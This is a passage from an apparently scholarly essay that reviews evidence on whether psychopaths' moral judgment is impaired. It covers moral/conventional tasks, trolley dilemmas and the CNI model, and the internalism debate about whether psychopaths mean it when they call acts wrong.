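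The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts. This is better evidence about adults than Blair's, since the sample was ten times as large as his psychopathic group and the design removed the motive that made his results hard to interpret. With 109 people, a study has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .27, so Aharoni and colleagues could easily have missed a weaker relationship. A deficit limited to the highest scorers might also barely affect a correlation across the whole group.

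Some parts of the checklist did predict performance, and so did IQ. Each of the checklist's two factors divides into two facets, and Levy reports that offenders who scored higher on the affective facet, which includes callousness, did worse. This is the facet most relevant to Blair's theory, so the result deserves more weight than an unexpected association elsewhere on the checklist would, though a single association among several facets could still be a coincidence.

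A total score can also hide effects that cancel out. When 100 adult male offenders ranked crimes by how much punishment they deserved, their total scores had no linear relationship with performance. But offenders with higher interpersonal and affective scores did better, while those with higher impulsive and antisocial scores did worse. Callous traits were associated with worse performance in telling moral wrongs from breaches of convention but better performance in ranking crimes, so it is hard to say that callousness damages moral judgment in general.

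Levy objects that Aharoni and colleagues asked offenders to predict what most people would think, whereas Blair had asked his patients what they themselves thought. An anthropologist can learn which acts people in a society consider wrong without agreeing with them, and a psychopath might do the same. Levy adds that telling the offenders how many acts belonged in each category made the task easier, especially for intelligent people who could look for a pattern. He concludes that the offenders may have known how other people use the word "wrong" without believing that the acts were wrong.

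This is a good objection to the claim that the 2012 study shows normal moral judgment. Nichols's premise is about what psychopaths judge, and a person can predict other people's judgments without sharing them. But the objection doesn't show that the offenders disagreed with the answers they gave. Levy himself treats this as an empirical question, and predicts that psychopaths would deny that some moral rules are binding on them if they were asked the right questions and had no reason to make a good impression.

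In 2014, after Levy's article appeared, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl published another study that separated what offenders personally endorsed from what they knew society prescribed. Sackris counts it as another failure to reproduce Blair's result. If he is right, Levy's distinction between believing and predicting cannot defend Blair's finding. However, asking offenders for their own opinions brings back the incentive that the forced choice removed, and an offender who knows the accepted answer can present it as his own opinion.

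Reviewers of the wider literature have mostly agreed with Sackris. He cites a 2020 systematic review of 25 years of research, which concluded that clinically diagnosed psychopaths appear "equally capable" of making moral judgments. Larsen, citing several reviews, accepts that psychopaths may differ slightly on some tests but says the differences are not robust.

Some studies have found differences in psychopaths' moral judgments. Sackris describes a 2016 study by Fede and colleagues in which psychopaths were more likely than others to rate words for wrong acts, such as stealing, as "not wrong". Levy cites research on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's five moral foundations, which are broad areas of moral concern. People high in psychopathy scored lower on harm and fairness but normally, or nearly so, on authority, loyalty and purity. If their moral judgment differs, the difference may lie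 mainly in how much harm and unfairness matter to them, and a test of whether they can tell moral rules from conventional ones could easily miss it.

### Does the task measure moral judgment?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* covers a long-running dispute over whether the distinction is real and important. Researchers in Turiel's tradition hold that people characteristically judge acts that involve harm, injustice or rights violations to be serious, and wrong everywhere, whatever an authority says. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, observe that almost all the evidence for this comes from stories about harms that small children might commit in a schoolyard. They find it odd that Blair used such stories even with psychopathic murderers.

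Kelly and colleagues asked 1,635 adults recruited online about a wider range of harms. In one story, an officer on a cargo ship 300 years ago, when whipping was common and legal, gives a sailor five lashes for being drunk on watch. In another, an officer on a modern ship does the same in 2004. If people regard harm as wrong at all times, they should condemn both officers or neither. Other stories varied whether an authority allowed the act, as with a teacher who spanks a student. Kelly and colleagues conclude that these harms did not produce the pattern found with schoolyard harms.

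A defender of the task can answer that someone who excuses the earlier officer may think the whipping was not unjust, given what sailors then accepted. If so, she doesn't see it as a moral wrong, and her answer is no evidence about how people treat moral wrongs. Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza have criticized the study, and three of its authors replied in *On the Morality of Harm*. But on this defense, researchers need to know whether a person thinks an act unjust before they can tell whether it is a moral case for that person, so they can't assume that their moral stories are moral ones for a psychopath.

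People also often treat harmless acts as moral wrongs, and this converse problem bears more directly on Blair's patients. Kelly and colleagues cite a study of children in traditional Arab villages in Israel, who gave most of the answers that count as moral when asked about mixed-sex bathing and calling a teacher by his first name. They also cite Nichols's finding that American children regard disgusting breaches of etiquette as serious, wrong everywhere, and wrong even if an authority permits them. American college students agreed, except that they did not think the rules held everywhere. Nobody infers from this that the villagers or the students cannot make moral judgments. A psychopath who says it would be wrong for a boy to wear a skirt to school even if the teacher allowed it is giving the same kind of answer, so that answer alone can't show that he lacks moral concepts.

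Levy adds that the signs of a moral rule often do not occur together. Pinching someone hurts, but it is less serious than blocking the entrance to a freeway at rush hour. Punching people is normally a moral wrong, but boxers agree to be punched. Someone who believes that cruelty is wrong because God forbids it makes morality depend on an authority, but still understands morality.

Sackris goes further and suggests that psychopaths have no impairment of moral judgment because there is no separate capacity to impair. He argues that people make moral judgments using many brain processes that they also use for other judgments. If so, damage to those processes should affect other judgments too. But people can be bad at one kind of judgment even if no brain region is dedicated to it. A person with no sense of smell, for example, will judge wine badly. A psychopath might similarly lack some input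 that matters more in moral judgments than in others. Sackris's argument counts against the idea of a broken moral faculty, but it doesn't rule out a narrower deficit.

### What remains of Nichols's first premise

Nichols's premise is that psychopaths' moral judgment is defective. If this means that psychopaths in general can't tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, the evidence doesn't support it. That claim rests on six men whose answers have several possible explanations, and a larger study of adults found no relationship between total psychopathy scores and the ability to make the distinction.

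Some evidence supports the weaker premise that people with psychopathic traits, particularly the affective ones, may find it harder to tell which acts would still be wrong if an authority allowed them, and may refer to victims less when they explain why an act is wrong. This evidence comes from the studies of children and adolescents and from the result for the affective facet, but none of it shows a large or consistent effect.

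The weaker premise gives Nichols's argument much less support, because it describes a difference of degree that several things could contribute to. One is intelligence, which he treats as normal in psychopaths and irrelevant to their moral failings. In the 2012 study, IQ predicted how well offenders sorted moral wrongs from conventional ones, as an empirical rationalist would expect if the sorting takes reasoning. The forced-choice format may have exaggerated the link with IQ, as Levy suspects, but Nichols can't use the task as evidence of a purely emotional defect while performance on it also varies with intelligence.

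Sentimentalists also can't comfortably accept that psychopaths judge as other people do, since that would suggest that moral judgment doesn't require guilt or compassion. But it would suggest this only if psychopaths mean their answers, and sorting acts correctly doesn't show that they do.

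## What do psychopaths say about sacrificing one person to save several?

Nearly everyone condemns hitting a classmate, so a psychopath who condemns it may only be repeating what he has heard. He is less able to repeat a standard answer to sacrificial dilemmas, because people disagree about what to do in them. Researchers have used these dilemmas to look for differences in moral judgment that the moral/conventional task might miss.

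In the two best-known cases, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can pull a lever that diverts the trolley to another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, he can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Both acts kill one person and save five, but most people find it more acceptable to pull the lever than to push the man. Psychologists call cases like the footbridge "personal", because the killer uses direct physical force, and cases like the switch "impersonal". They call the choice to sacrifice someone "utilitarian", because utilitarians judge acts by their overall consequences. They call the refusal "deontological", because it respects a duty not to kill.

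One explanation for the difference, according to Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, is that most people don't want to inflict direct physical harm on anyone. If so, psychopaths should find it easier to push the man, since they feel little empathy or guilt. Patients with ventromedial damage, who also have blunted social emotions, had already shown this pattern. In 2007, Koenigs and colleagues reported that these patients judged impersonal cases as other people do but endorsed more of the personal sacrifices. (This is awkward for Roskies, who relied on such patients giving the usual verdicts about hypothetical cases.)

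If psychopaths favored sacrifice too, sentimentalists would have some evidence that ordinary verdicts depend on feeling. But they would still have to show that psychopaths' judgment is defective, as Nichols's argument requires. Many utilitarians think it is right to push the man, and the psychologist Joshua Greene has argued that the usual refusal is irrational because it ignores the consequences. On Greene's view, a psychopath who would push the man judges this case better than most people do.

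### Conflicting results

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopaths and 23 other offenders at a forensic psychiatric center in the Netherlands, and to 35 healthy men from outside the center. They asked participants whether they would carry out the act in each dilemma. All three groups said yes more often to impersonal sacrifices than to personal ones, and the groups did not differ significantly on either kind. Unlike the other two groups, the psychopaths showed no significant rise in the stress hormone cortisol during a stressful test, so they seem to have had the blunted emotions that the prediction requires.

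Cima and colleagues concluded that normal social emotions are not necessary for this kind of moral judgment. But with 14 psychopaths and 35 healthy men, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is large, about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The psychopaths said yes more often than the comparison groups in eight of the 11 personal dilemmas where the sacrifice would benefit other people, and in four the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points. These differences may be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real one. The researchers also set the cutoff for psychopathy at a checklist score of 26 instead of the usual 30.

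Glenn, Raine and colleagues (2009) gave the same dilemmas to psychopaths outside prison and also found no difference in their answers, although the psychopaths' brain activity was unusual. But Bartels and Pizarro (2011) gave 208 undergraduates a psychopathy questionnaire and found a correlation of .38 between psychopathic traits and willingness to sacrifice someone. Koenigs and colleagues (2012) tested 48 male prisoners with the checklist and found a correlation of .33.

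Koenigs and colleagues also divided their psychopaths by how anxious they were. Many researchers think that primary psychopaths, who have little anxiety, have a different condition from secondary psychopaths, who are anxious. The low-anxious psychopaths endorsed more personal sacrifices than the high-anxious psychopaths or the other prisoners. *Somatic Marker Production Deficits Do Not Explain the Relationship between Psychopathic Traits and Utilitarian Moral Decision Making* reports a similar split on a questionnaire, with primary traits linked to more utilitarian answers and secondary traits not. This might explain why Cima and colleagues found no difference, if their 14 psychopaths included many anxious ones. But dividing the psychopaths left Koenigs and colleagues with very small groups.

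Kahane and colleagues (2015) got conflicting results from four samples of 190 to 283 people, all given the same psychopathy questionnaire. The correlations between psychopathy scores and utilitarian answers were .29, .22, −.05 and −.33, so in the last sample people with more psychopathic traits tended to be less utilitarian. The paper's title states its main conclusion, that "utilitarian" judgments in sacrificial dilemmas "do not reflect impartial concern for the greater good".

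### How large is the difference?

Marshall and colleagues combined 27 samples totaling 4,376 people. They included studies of sacrificial dilemmas and studies of moral reasoning, in which participants say which considerations matter most to a moral problem. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was .14 (95 percent confidence interval .06 to .22). It was .16 for the dilemmas and .10 for moral reasoning, which was not statistically significant.

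A correlation of .16 is small. Psychopathy scores account for less than 3 percent of the variation in people's answers. About 55 percent of people with above-average psychopathy scores would be more willing than average to sacrifice someone, compared with about 45 percent of people with below-average scores. Trying to identify psychopaths from their answers to trolley problems would therefore work little better than chance.

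Even these figures may be too high. The overall correlation was .18 in published studies but only .03 in unpublished ones, as one would expect if researchers tend not to publish null results. However, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06), and two other checks showed no clear sign of publication bias.

The results also varied widely, and Marshall and colleagues estimated that 85 percent of the variation between samples reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The choice of questionnaire may be one of these differences. The correlation with utilitarian answers was .30 in the four samples that used the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale but only .06 in the eight that used the Levenson scale, although both are supposed to measure psychopathic traits. Only two samples, Cima's and Koenigs's, combined the dilemmas with Hare's checklist. They included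 80 men, and their average correlation of .19 was not significant. The meta-analysis is therefore mostly evidence about ordinary people with more or fewer psychopathic traits.

Psychopathy was no more closely related to answers about personal dilemmas (a correlation of .06) than to answers about impersonal ones (.09). This also counts against the original explanation. If psychopaths favored sacrifice because physical harm doesn't disturb them, the correlation should be higher for personal dilemmas. The correlation was larger, .26, in studies that reported only a combined score.

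Poor measurement could hide a stronger relationship. In *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment*, Marshall, Watts and colleagues (2017) gave 191 undergraduates two psychopathy questionnaires and a set of dilemmas, and found almost no relationship between their psychopathy scores and their answers. (The meta-analysis included these data.) But the students' answers were not very consistent from one dilemma to the next. The reliability of the personal dilemmas was only .43, where 1 would be perfect, and that alone would make the observed correlation about a third smaller than the true one.

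The tests of moral reasoning are based on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory. In his best-known problem, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Researchers score the reasons people give, not the decision. Fear of jail counts as less advanced than an appeal to a universal principle, such as the value of human life. On one common score, people with more psychopathic traits relied somewhat less on universal principles (r = −.22). Among the 191 students, those who were more selfish and manipulative also relied on them less, even after the researchers accounted for verbal intelligence. Lower verbal intelligence alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. These students may have reasoned less well, or they may equally have understood the principles but ranked them low because they cared less about them.

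Marshall and colleagues also combined studies of Haidt's five moral foundations, covering 4,294 people. The evidence that Levy cited had shown a difference mainly for harm and fairness. In the combined studies, psychopathic traits correlated negatively with concern for harm (−.26), fairness (−.17), purity (−.15) and authority (−.14), but had no significant relationship with loyalty. So people with more psychopathic traits seem to give less weight to most moral concerns, not only to those that involve a suffering victim.

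### Indifference to harm or concern for the greater good?

If people with more psychopathic traits are somewhat more willing to push the man, they might want to save as many lives as possible, or they might not mind killing him. An ordinary sacrificial dilemma can't separate these motives, because both lead to the same answer. They might also prefer doing something to doing nothing, which would favor the utilitarian option in nearly all of these dilemmas because that option requires action.

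The CNI model is a statistical method for separating the three. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, review the research that uses it. Its three letters stand for three quantities between 0 and 1:

- C is sensitivity to consequences for the greater good.
- N is sensitivity to moral norms, such as the norm against killing and the norm that one should save a life.
- I is a general preference for inaction, with .5 meaning no preference either way.

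Participants answer four versions of each dilemma. In one set, the participant directs a hospital where a foreign student has caught a contagious virus. She has an immune deficiency, so the only drug that would stop the virus from spreading would kill her. In two versions, the participant decides whether to give her the drug. In the other two, the virus itself will kill her unless she goes home for treatment, but taking her out of quarantine could spread it. The virus is deadly to children and old people in some versions and causes only stomach cramps in others.

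The model treats each answer as the outcome of up to three steps. With probability C, the person does whatever has the better consequences. If the choice isn't based on consequences (probability 1 − C), the person follows the norm with probability N. If it isn't based on the norm either, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. Adding the probabilities of the routes that end in inaction gives one equation for each version. The last two columns give the results when C = .2 and I = .5.

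| Version | Probability of inaction | N = .6 | N = .3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting, acting does more good (a fatal drug stops a deadly virus) | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | .64 | .52 |
| Norm forbids acting, acting does less good (a fatal drug stops stomach cramps) | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | .84 | .72 |
| Norm requires acting, acting does more good (saving her risks spreading cramps) | (1 − C)(1 − N)I | .16 | .28 |
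| Norm requires acting, acting does less good (saving her risks spreading a deadly virus) | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | .36 | .48 |

The first version has the same structure as the footbridge case. When N is .6, the norm determines the answer with probability .8 × .6 = .48. Neither consequences nor the norm determines it with probability .8 × .4 = .32, and half of those cases end in inaction, which adds .16. The total probability of inaction is therefore .64. If N falls to .3, the same calculation gives .24 + .28 = .52. The person then gives the fatal drug 48 percent of the time instead of 36, and would look more utilitarian in an ordinary trolley study. But C hasn't changed, so the person doesn't care more about the greater good.

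In the second version, the person with the lower N is also more likely to kill the student just to prevent stomach cramps, 28 percent of the time instead of 16. If the person instead cared more about consequences, so that C rose to .4 while N stayed at .6, the chance of giving the drug would rise to 52 percent when it stopped a deadly virus but fall to 12 percent when it stopped only cramps. Researchers estimate C, N and I by finding the values that best fit people's answers to all four versions.

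Gawronski and Ng pooled the studies of psychopathy and found that people with more psychopathic traits were much less sensitive to moral norms (a correlation of −.45 with N), slightly less sensitive to the greater good (−.15 with C) and slightly more inclined to act (−.16 with I). Calling them utilitarian would wrongly suggest that they are more sensitive to the greater good.

The result for norms is also the most reliable. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment* reports a preregistered study of 443 people, meaning that the researchers published their plan before collecting the data. People with more psychopathic traits had lower N, but the traits had no reliable relationship with C or I. The interpersonal and affective facets of psychopathy accounted for the link with N. A study of Chinese students, *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths in Chinese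 Culture?*, found the same pattern for all three.

Paruzel-Czachura and Farny (2023) gave 702 Polish participants both the trolley cases and the CNI dilemmas. The journalist Eric Dolan (2023) reports in *New scientific findings provide a deeper understanding of how psychopathic traits influence moral decisions* that higher scores on every psychopathy scale went with more willingness to push the man and less sensitivity to norms. Only fearless dominance, one of the more benign traits, went with greater sensitivity to consequences. Since the same people answered both kinds of question, this is good evidence that a seemingly utilitarian answer in the footbridge case can come from giving less weight to the norm against killing.

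Other research has found a partly different pattern. *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* measures the rejection of harm separately from the pursuit of good outcomes. Undergraduates with more primary traits were less likely to reject harm, as the CNI results would suggest. But those with more secondary traits were more likely to choose the option with the best outcome, so at least some people with psychopathic traits may give more weight to consequences than other people do.

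The CNI results are limited to psychopathic traits rather than diagnosed psychopathy, since none of the 67 studies that Gawronski and Ng list tested prisoners. Careless answers could also lower N, because someone who clicked at random would score near zero on both N and C, and people with psychopathic traits may well answer a long questionnaire less carefully. But carelessness alone should lower C as well as N, and psychopathic traits correlate three times as strongly with N as with C.

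Low sensitivity to norms could come from a lack of feeling, as sentimentalists would expect, or from a lack of thought. In four studies, people with more empathic concern had higher N scores but not reliably higher C scores, which suggests that feeling for the victim makes people respect the norm against harming her. But reasoning affects N too. In three British studies, participants were more sensitive to norms when researchers told them to think about reasons for their choices than when they told them to respond intuitively. These were experiments, whereas the findings on empathy and psychopathy are correlations. An empirical rationalist can therefore say that people with psychopathic traits score low on N partly because they don't consider the reasons behind the norm, though no one has shown this.

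### Judging and choosing

People often do things they think are wrong. Psychologists use the term *judgment–action gap* for the difference between what people judge to be right and what they choose or do. This gap could reconcile the conflicting studies, since psychopaths might judge sacrifices as other people do but be more willing to carry them out.

Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, presented 102 French students with ten dilemmas. In one, deadly fumes are rising toward 53 hospital patients, and the participant can divert the fumes to a room where one patient is sleeping. For each dilemma, the students said whether the sacrifice was acceptable and whether they would make it. Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would make such sacrifices, but no more likely to call them acceptable.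 The affective and interpersonal traits accounted for the result. A ten-point rise on the subscale measuring these traits increased the odds of choosing sacrifice by about half.

The evidence for this gap is weak. The relationship between total psychopathy scores and choice was barely significant (p = .048). Tassy and colleagues also analyzed the two questions separately, and a significant result for one but not the other doesn't show that the two results differ. Also, 91 of the 102 students were women, while nearly all the prison research is on men.

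Tassy and colleagues suggest that Cima's group found no difference because they asked about judgment ("Is it moral for you to"), while Bartels and Koenigs asked about choice. But Cima and colleagues describe asking about choice too. In *Moral identity in psychopathy*, Glenn, Koleva and colleagues (2010) asked 214 online volunteers a question about judgment, whether each sacrifice was "morally appropriate", and those with more psychopathic traits still said yes more often (β = .27). The wording of the question therefore can't explain the conflicting results.

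Research with the CNI model gives further reason to doubt that psychopathy combines intact moral judgment with abnormal choice. Gawronski and Ng report that people in general are less sensitive to norms when they say what they would do than when they say what is acceptable, so some gap between the two answers is normal. Psychopathic traits are associated with lower sensitivity to norms on both questions.

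A more recent study, *Rational, emotional, or both?*, compared the judgments and choices of criminal offenders scored on the checklist. Total scores had no meaningful relationship with the offenders' answers, but different facets of psychopathy predicted opposite decisions. If this result holds up, two prisoners with the same total score may respond to the footbridge case in opposite ways, and studies that report only total scores will tend to find no relationship.

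In all of this research, a "choice" is a questionnaire answer about a hypothetical dilemma. A student who says he would divert the fumes may be wrong about what he would do.

### Do psychopaths know but not care?

Cima and colleagues interpret their results as showing that psychopaths know what is right and wrong but do not care. Marshall and colleagues think their meta-analysis makes this a serious possibility. If it is true, it is a problem for both sentimentalists and internalists.

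The dilemmas are poor evidence that psychopaths know right from wrong. A man can give the most common answer to the footbridge case without understanding why killing is wrong, and he can give an unusual answer because he is a convinced utilitarian. Cima and colleagues also asked the men directly how important it is to keep promises and not to steal, partly to check whether they were lying about the dilemmas. The psychopaths' scores were close to those of the other groups, but anyone willing to lie about the dilemmas could have lied in answering these questions too.

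Other evidence suggests that people with psychopathic traits don't fully share other people's knowledge of accepted norms. In one study that Gawronski and Ng describe, researchers asked some participants whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. Levy suspected that the offenders in the forced-choice task knew society's standards without accepting them. If that were true of people with psychopathic traits in general, the traits should be related only to answers about personal standards. But the traits were related to sensitivity to norms in both sets of answers. People with more of these traits seem to have different standards of their own and a somewhat different idea of what others condemn.

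Cima and colleagues also did not measure whether psychopaths care. They inferred indifference from the contrast between the men's normal answers and their crimes. But the non-psychopathic offenders in the study also gave normal answers and had also committed serious crimes. Among them, 35 percent had committed murder and 48 percent sexual offenses, compared with 29 and 36 percent of the psychopaths. By the same reasoning, these offenders would also know right from wrong and not care. Some of them may have cared and acted from anger, addiction or poor self-control, and the same could be true of some of the psychopaths.

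Glenn and colleagues come closer to measuring whether people care. They studied moral identity, which is how far people see traits such as being caring, fair and honest as central to who they are. In a sample of 204 volunteers, those with more psychopathic traits had a much weaker moral identity (β = −.55). In a second sample of 221, such people attached less importance to moral traits but about as much as others did to practical ones, such as being logical or funny. The link between psychopathic traits and moral identity was nearly the same in the group of 214 who judged the dilemmas, and it hardly changed when the researchers controlled for their verdicts. So these people's opinions about sacrificing one person to save several don't explain why morality is less important to their view of themselves.

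This is better evidence for "don't care" than answers to trolley problems are, but the two questionnaires partly measure the same thing. People report on one whether they are callous and manipulative, and on the other whether being kind and honest matters to them. Glenn and colleagues also did not measure behavior, so they could not test whether a weak moral identity leads people to act badly.

A weak moral identity is also not enough to make the case against internalism. A man may think that kindness has little to do with who he is and still feel faintly reluctant to push a stranger off a bridge, and most internalists would accept that reluctance as sufficient motivation.

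## Do psychopaths mean it when they call an act wrong?

Psychopaths in prison give much the same verdicts as other prisoners about which acts are wrong, and some of them have committed such acts without any visible reluctance. Externalists can use this combination to argue against internalism:

1. Some psychopaths sincerely judge that certain acts are wrong.
2. These psychopaths have no motivation at all to avoid those acts.
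3. If unconditional internalism is true, nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong and have no motivation to avoid it.
4. So unconditional internalism is false.

Conditional internalists accept that a practically irrational person can make a moral judgment and be unmoved by it. To refute them, an externalist must add that at least one of these psychopaths is practically rational. One psychopath would be enough to refute either kind of internalist, because internalists think the connection between judgment and motivation holds without exception. But all the premises have to be true of the same person. If some psychopaths in one study judge normally and some in another study are unmoved, it doesn't follow that any psychopath both judges normally and is unmoved.

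### The inverted-commas reply

The usual internalist reply denies the first premise. The British moral philosopher R. M. Hare (not Robert Hare, the psychologist who devised the checklist) set it out in *The Language of Morals* (1952). He observed that a man who says "I ought to repay him" may mean only that the standards most people accept require repayment, or that he feels obliged to repay. Or he may be making a value judgment of his own, in which case, Hare held, he must also accept the command "let me repay him". Someone who is only reporting other people's standards uses "ought" in inverted commas, as a historian may call a duel "honorable" to report what the duelists thought of it.

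If psychopaths use "wrong" this way, internalists can explain both the normal verdicts and the indifference. A psychopath sorts acts correctly because he has learned which ones other people condemn, and he is unmoved because he doesn't condemn them himself. Levy gives a version of this reply when objecting that offenders in the forced-choice task may have been predicting other people's answers.

However, Hare offered his test mainly as a proposal about terminology. An externalist can accept the terminology and still say that the psychopath believes the act is wrong, even if he isn't making what Hare calls a value judgment.

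Smith further supports the reply with a comparison to color. He imagines a woman, blind from birth, with a device that lets her feel through her skin what kind of light a surface reflects. She calls tomatoes red as reliably as anyone. Some philosophers say she lacks the concept of red because she has never seen the color, while others say she has it because she uses the word correctly. Smith points out that citing her reliability can't settle the dispute, which is about whether reliability is enough. For the same reason, he thinks, externalists can't prove that psychopaths make moral judgments by showing that they use the word "wrong" correctly.

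This answers one externalist argument but gives no reason to accept internalism. Neither the woman's reliability nor her blindness settles whether she has the concept of red. Similarly, a psychopath's indifference doesn't settle whether he has the concept of wrongness.

David Brink, an externalist, defended the amoralist in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). He thinks the inverted-commas reply fails to take a familiar kind of skeptic seriously. Someone can ask why he should care about what is really wrong, not just about what his neighbors call wrong. Suppose a man lives in a town where nobody else thinks eating meat is wrong. He argues that it is wrong because animals suffer, but he eats it every day without reluctance. He can't be reporting local opinion, because he disagrees with it.

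An internalist could answer that this man is only applying other people's principles more consistently than they do, as a lawyer can show that a court misread a statute she despises. But an internalist could say the same of anyone who reasons well about morality and feels nothing. It is then hard to see how such a person could show that he had a moral belief of his own, except by being moved.

Michael Cholbi raised a related problem in 2006. People infer what someone believes partly from what motivates him. If a man says the ice is too thin to hold him and then walks across it, they doubt that he believed what he said. An internalist will therefore treat a psychopath's indifference as evidence that he has no moral belief, while an externalist will credit him with the belief because of what he says.

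Researchers can investigate whether a psychopath is lying when he calls an act wrong without taking a position on internalism, for example by removing his reasons to lie. But even if they established that he was sincere, Smith and Brink could still disagree about whether his statement expressed a moral judgment.

### No motivation, or very little?

The second premise is also hard to establish. Most internalists require only faint motivation, so a psychopath who sincerely thinks that theft is wrong and is slightly reluctant to steal refutes neither form of internalism. If he has no reluctance at all, he refutes the unconditional form, but he refutes the conditional form only if he is also practically rational.

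Weak motivation would count against the stronger claim that people's motivation to avoid an act matches how wrong they think it is. A man who sincerely rates murder 10 out of 10 for wrongness, but is no more reluctant to kill than to park illegally, would be a counterexample. Internalists seldom make this claim, because depression and fatigue can reduce people's motivation without changing their moral opinions.

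The physiological evidence suggests that psychopaths respond weakly to other people's distress, rather than not at all. Sackris reports that psychopathic men in Blair's 1997 study were "significantly less responsive" than others to pictures of crying faces. Even a complete lack of response would not settle whether psychopaths mean it when they call an act wrong, because people often do what they think is right calmly.

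Conduct is no easier to interpret. A psychopath who leaves a wallet on a table may be reluctant to steal or may have noticed a camera. To find out whether his moral judgments affect what he does, researchers would have to change his mind about whether an act was wrong while keeping his chances of gain and punishment the same. A change in his choices would suggest that the judgment had some influence, but if they saw no change, the effect might still have been too small to detect.

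Sackris has a different objection to the idea that blunted emotion leaves psychopaths unmoved by their moral judgments. If motivation depends on emotion, he argues, people with generally blunted emotions should also be unmoved by their other judgments and have trouble deciding what to eat or wear. But psychopaths plainly pursue things they want. This counts against the view that all their emotions are weak, but not against the view that their indifference comes from a weak response to other people's distress. The men in the 1997 study responded normally to a picture of a shark's mouth, so their emotional deficit seems to have been selective.

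### A neutral definition of moral judgment

The philosopher Victor Kumar observed in 2016 that each side seems to assume its own theory's criteria for what counts as a moral judgment. He proposed a criterion that favors neither. He treats moral judgment as a natural kind, a category whose nature scientists can discover, as chemists discovered what water is. On his account, a moral judgment typically treats a norm as serious, general, objective and independent of authority, which are roughly the features that the moral/conventional task measures.

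Kumar thinks that by this standard, psychopaths' capacity for moral judgment is impaired but not absent. Sackris notes that Kumar calls their judgments "proto moral judgments". If so, psychopaths don't refute internalism, which is a claim only about full moral judgments.

Kumar doesn't think this rescues internalism. He argues that internalists can't explain psychopaths' moral deficits. They can say that a psychopath has little moral motivation because his judgments are only partly moral, but this doesn't explain why his judgments are impaired. A theory on which emotion normally affects both judgment and motivation would at least suggest a common cause.

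Kumar's proposal depends on evidence that psychopaths' moral judgments are impaired, and Sackris lists him among the writers who relied on Blair's 1995 study. Later tests of the moral/conventional distinction gave much weaker evidence of impairment. If psychopaths treat moral norms as serious and independent of authority, they make full moral judgments by Kumar's standard, and any who were wholly unmoved by those judgments would be counterexamples to unconditional internalism.

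Sackris has a more basic objection to the proposal, because he denies that moral judgment is a single kind. He draws on a 2014 paper by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley, who reviewed attempts to find a feature common to all moral judgments and concluded that "nothing at all, at any level, unifies those kinds". Their conclusion supports his view that people have no separate capacity for moral judgment. He also cites Greene, who thinks that people apply two general systems to moral questions, one fast and automatic and the other slow and deliberate, like a camera's automatic and manual settings.

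The lack of a separate moral capacity in the brain is a weak objection to Kumar, because he groups moral judgments by how people treat the norms involved. Biologists likewise group predators by what they do, even though predators have no organ in common that other animals lack. A better objection is that these ways of treating norms often don't occur together. Kelly and colleagues found that people may condemn a harm in one century and excuse it in another, and people answer questions about some harmless acts in the way that counts as moral. Kumar could allow for exceptions, since a natural kind need not have sharp boundaries. But the more exceptions there are, the less his standard can help decide a disputed case such as psychopathy.

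If moral judgment has no common nature, internalism may be the wrong kind of theory for everyone, not only for psychopaths. *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality* begins with students who read Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries ought to give money to relieve famine. Their moral judgments usually move them, but here they fail to act. The article argues that neither internalists nor externalists explain this well, because both assume that a person's moral decisions about what to do form a distinct kind. Without that assumption, their dispute may be moot.

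That conclusion goes too far if internalism is a claim about every moral judgment. Even if moral judgments vary, a student who sincerely agreed with Singer but had no inclination to give would refute the unconditional form. The example is more useful as a warning about how to study psychopaths. A psychopath might be moved by his judgment that he should not betray a friend but not by his judgment that he should not rob a stranger. Researchers who ask only whether psychopaths make moral judgments could miss this difference.

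### Automatic reactions to words for wrongdoing

Sinnott-Armstrong, who also worked on the forced-choice study, has tried to find evidence of sincerity that doesn't depend on what psychopaths say. His online essay *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* discusses insanity defenses that excuse people who can't appreciate that their conduct is wrong. Courts distinguish appreciating this from merely knowing it, but the law leaves "appreciate" vague. He proposes that it requires an implicit moral attitude, an automatic negative reaction to wrongdoing that people can't consciously control.

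He reports that he and his collaborators tested prisoners for this reaction by flashing words such as "murder" and measuring whether they prompted negative responses. The words prompted such responses in prisoners with low psychopathy scores. In prisoners with high scores, words for moral wrongs had little or no effect, although other unpleasant words had their usual effect. He thinks these reactions are hard to fake because they take less than a second. He concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't appreciate them, and that their moral talk is in inverted commas.

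The essay doesn't name the study or give its sample or effect sizes, but *Implicit moral evaluations* (Cameron, Payne and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, 2016) describes a task of this kind in detail. A yellow word appears for a tenth of a second, followed by a blank screen and then a blue word. Participants must ignore the yellow word and press a key to say whether the blue word names a morally wrong act. They usually have only half a second to answer, so they make many mistakes. If seeing "murder" in yellow makes someone more likely to call "baking" wrong, the yellow word has influenced their answer even though they meant to ignore it.

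Cameron and colleagues analyzed the mistakes with a model much like the CNI model, using three probabilities. A participant judges the blue word correctly with probability I. If that fails, the yellow word decides the answer with probability U. If neither happens, the participant guesses "wrong" with probability B. The chance of calling a neutral act wrong is therefore:

(1 − I)U + (1 − I)(1 − U)B

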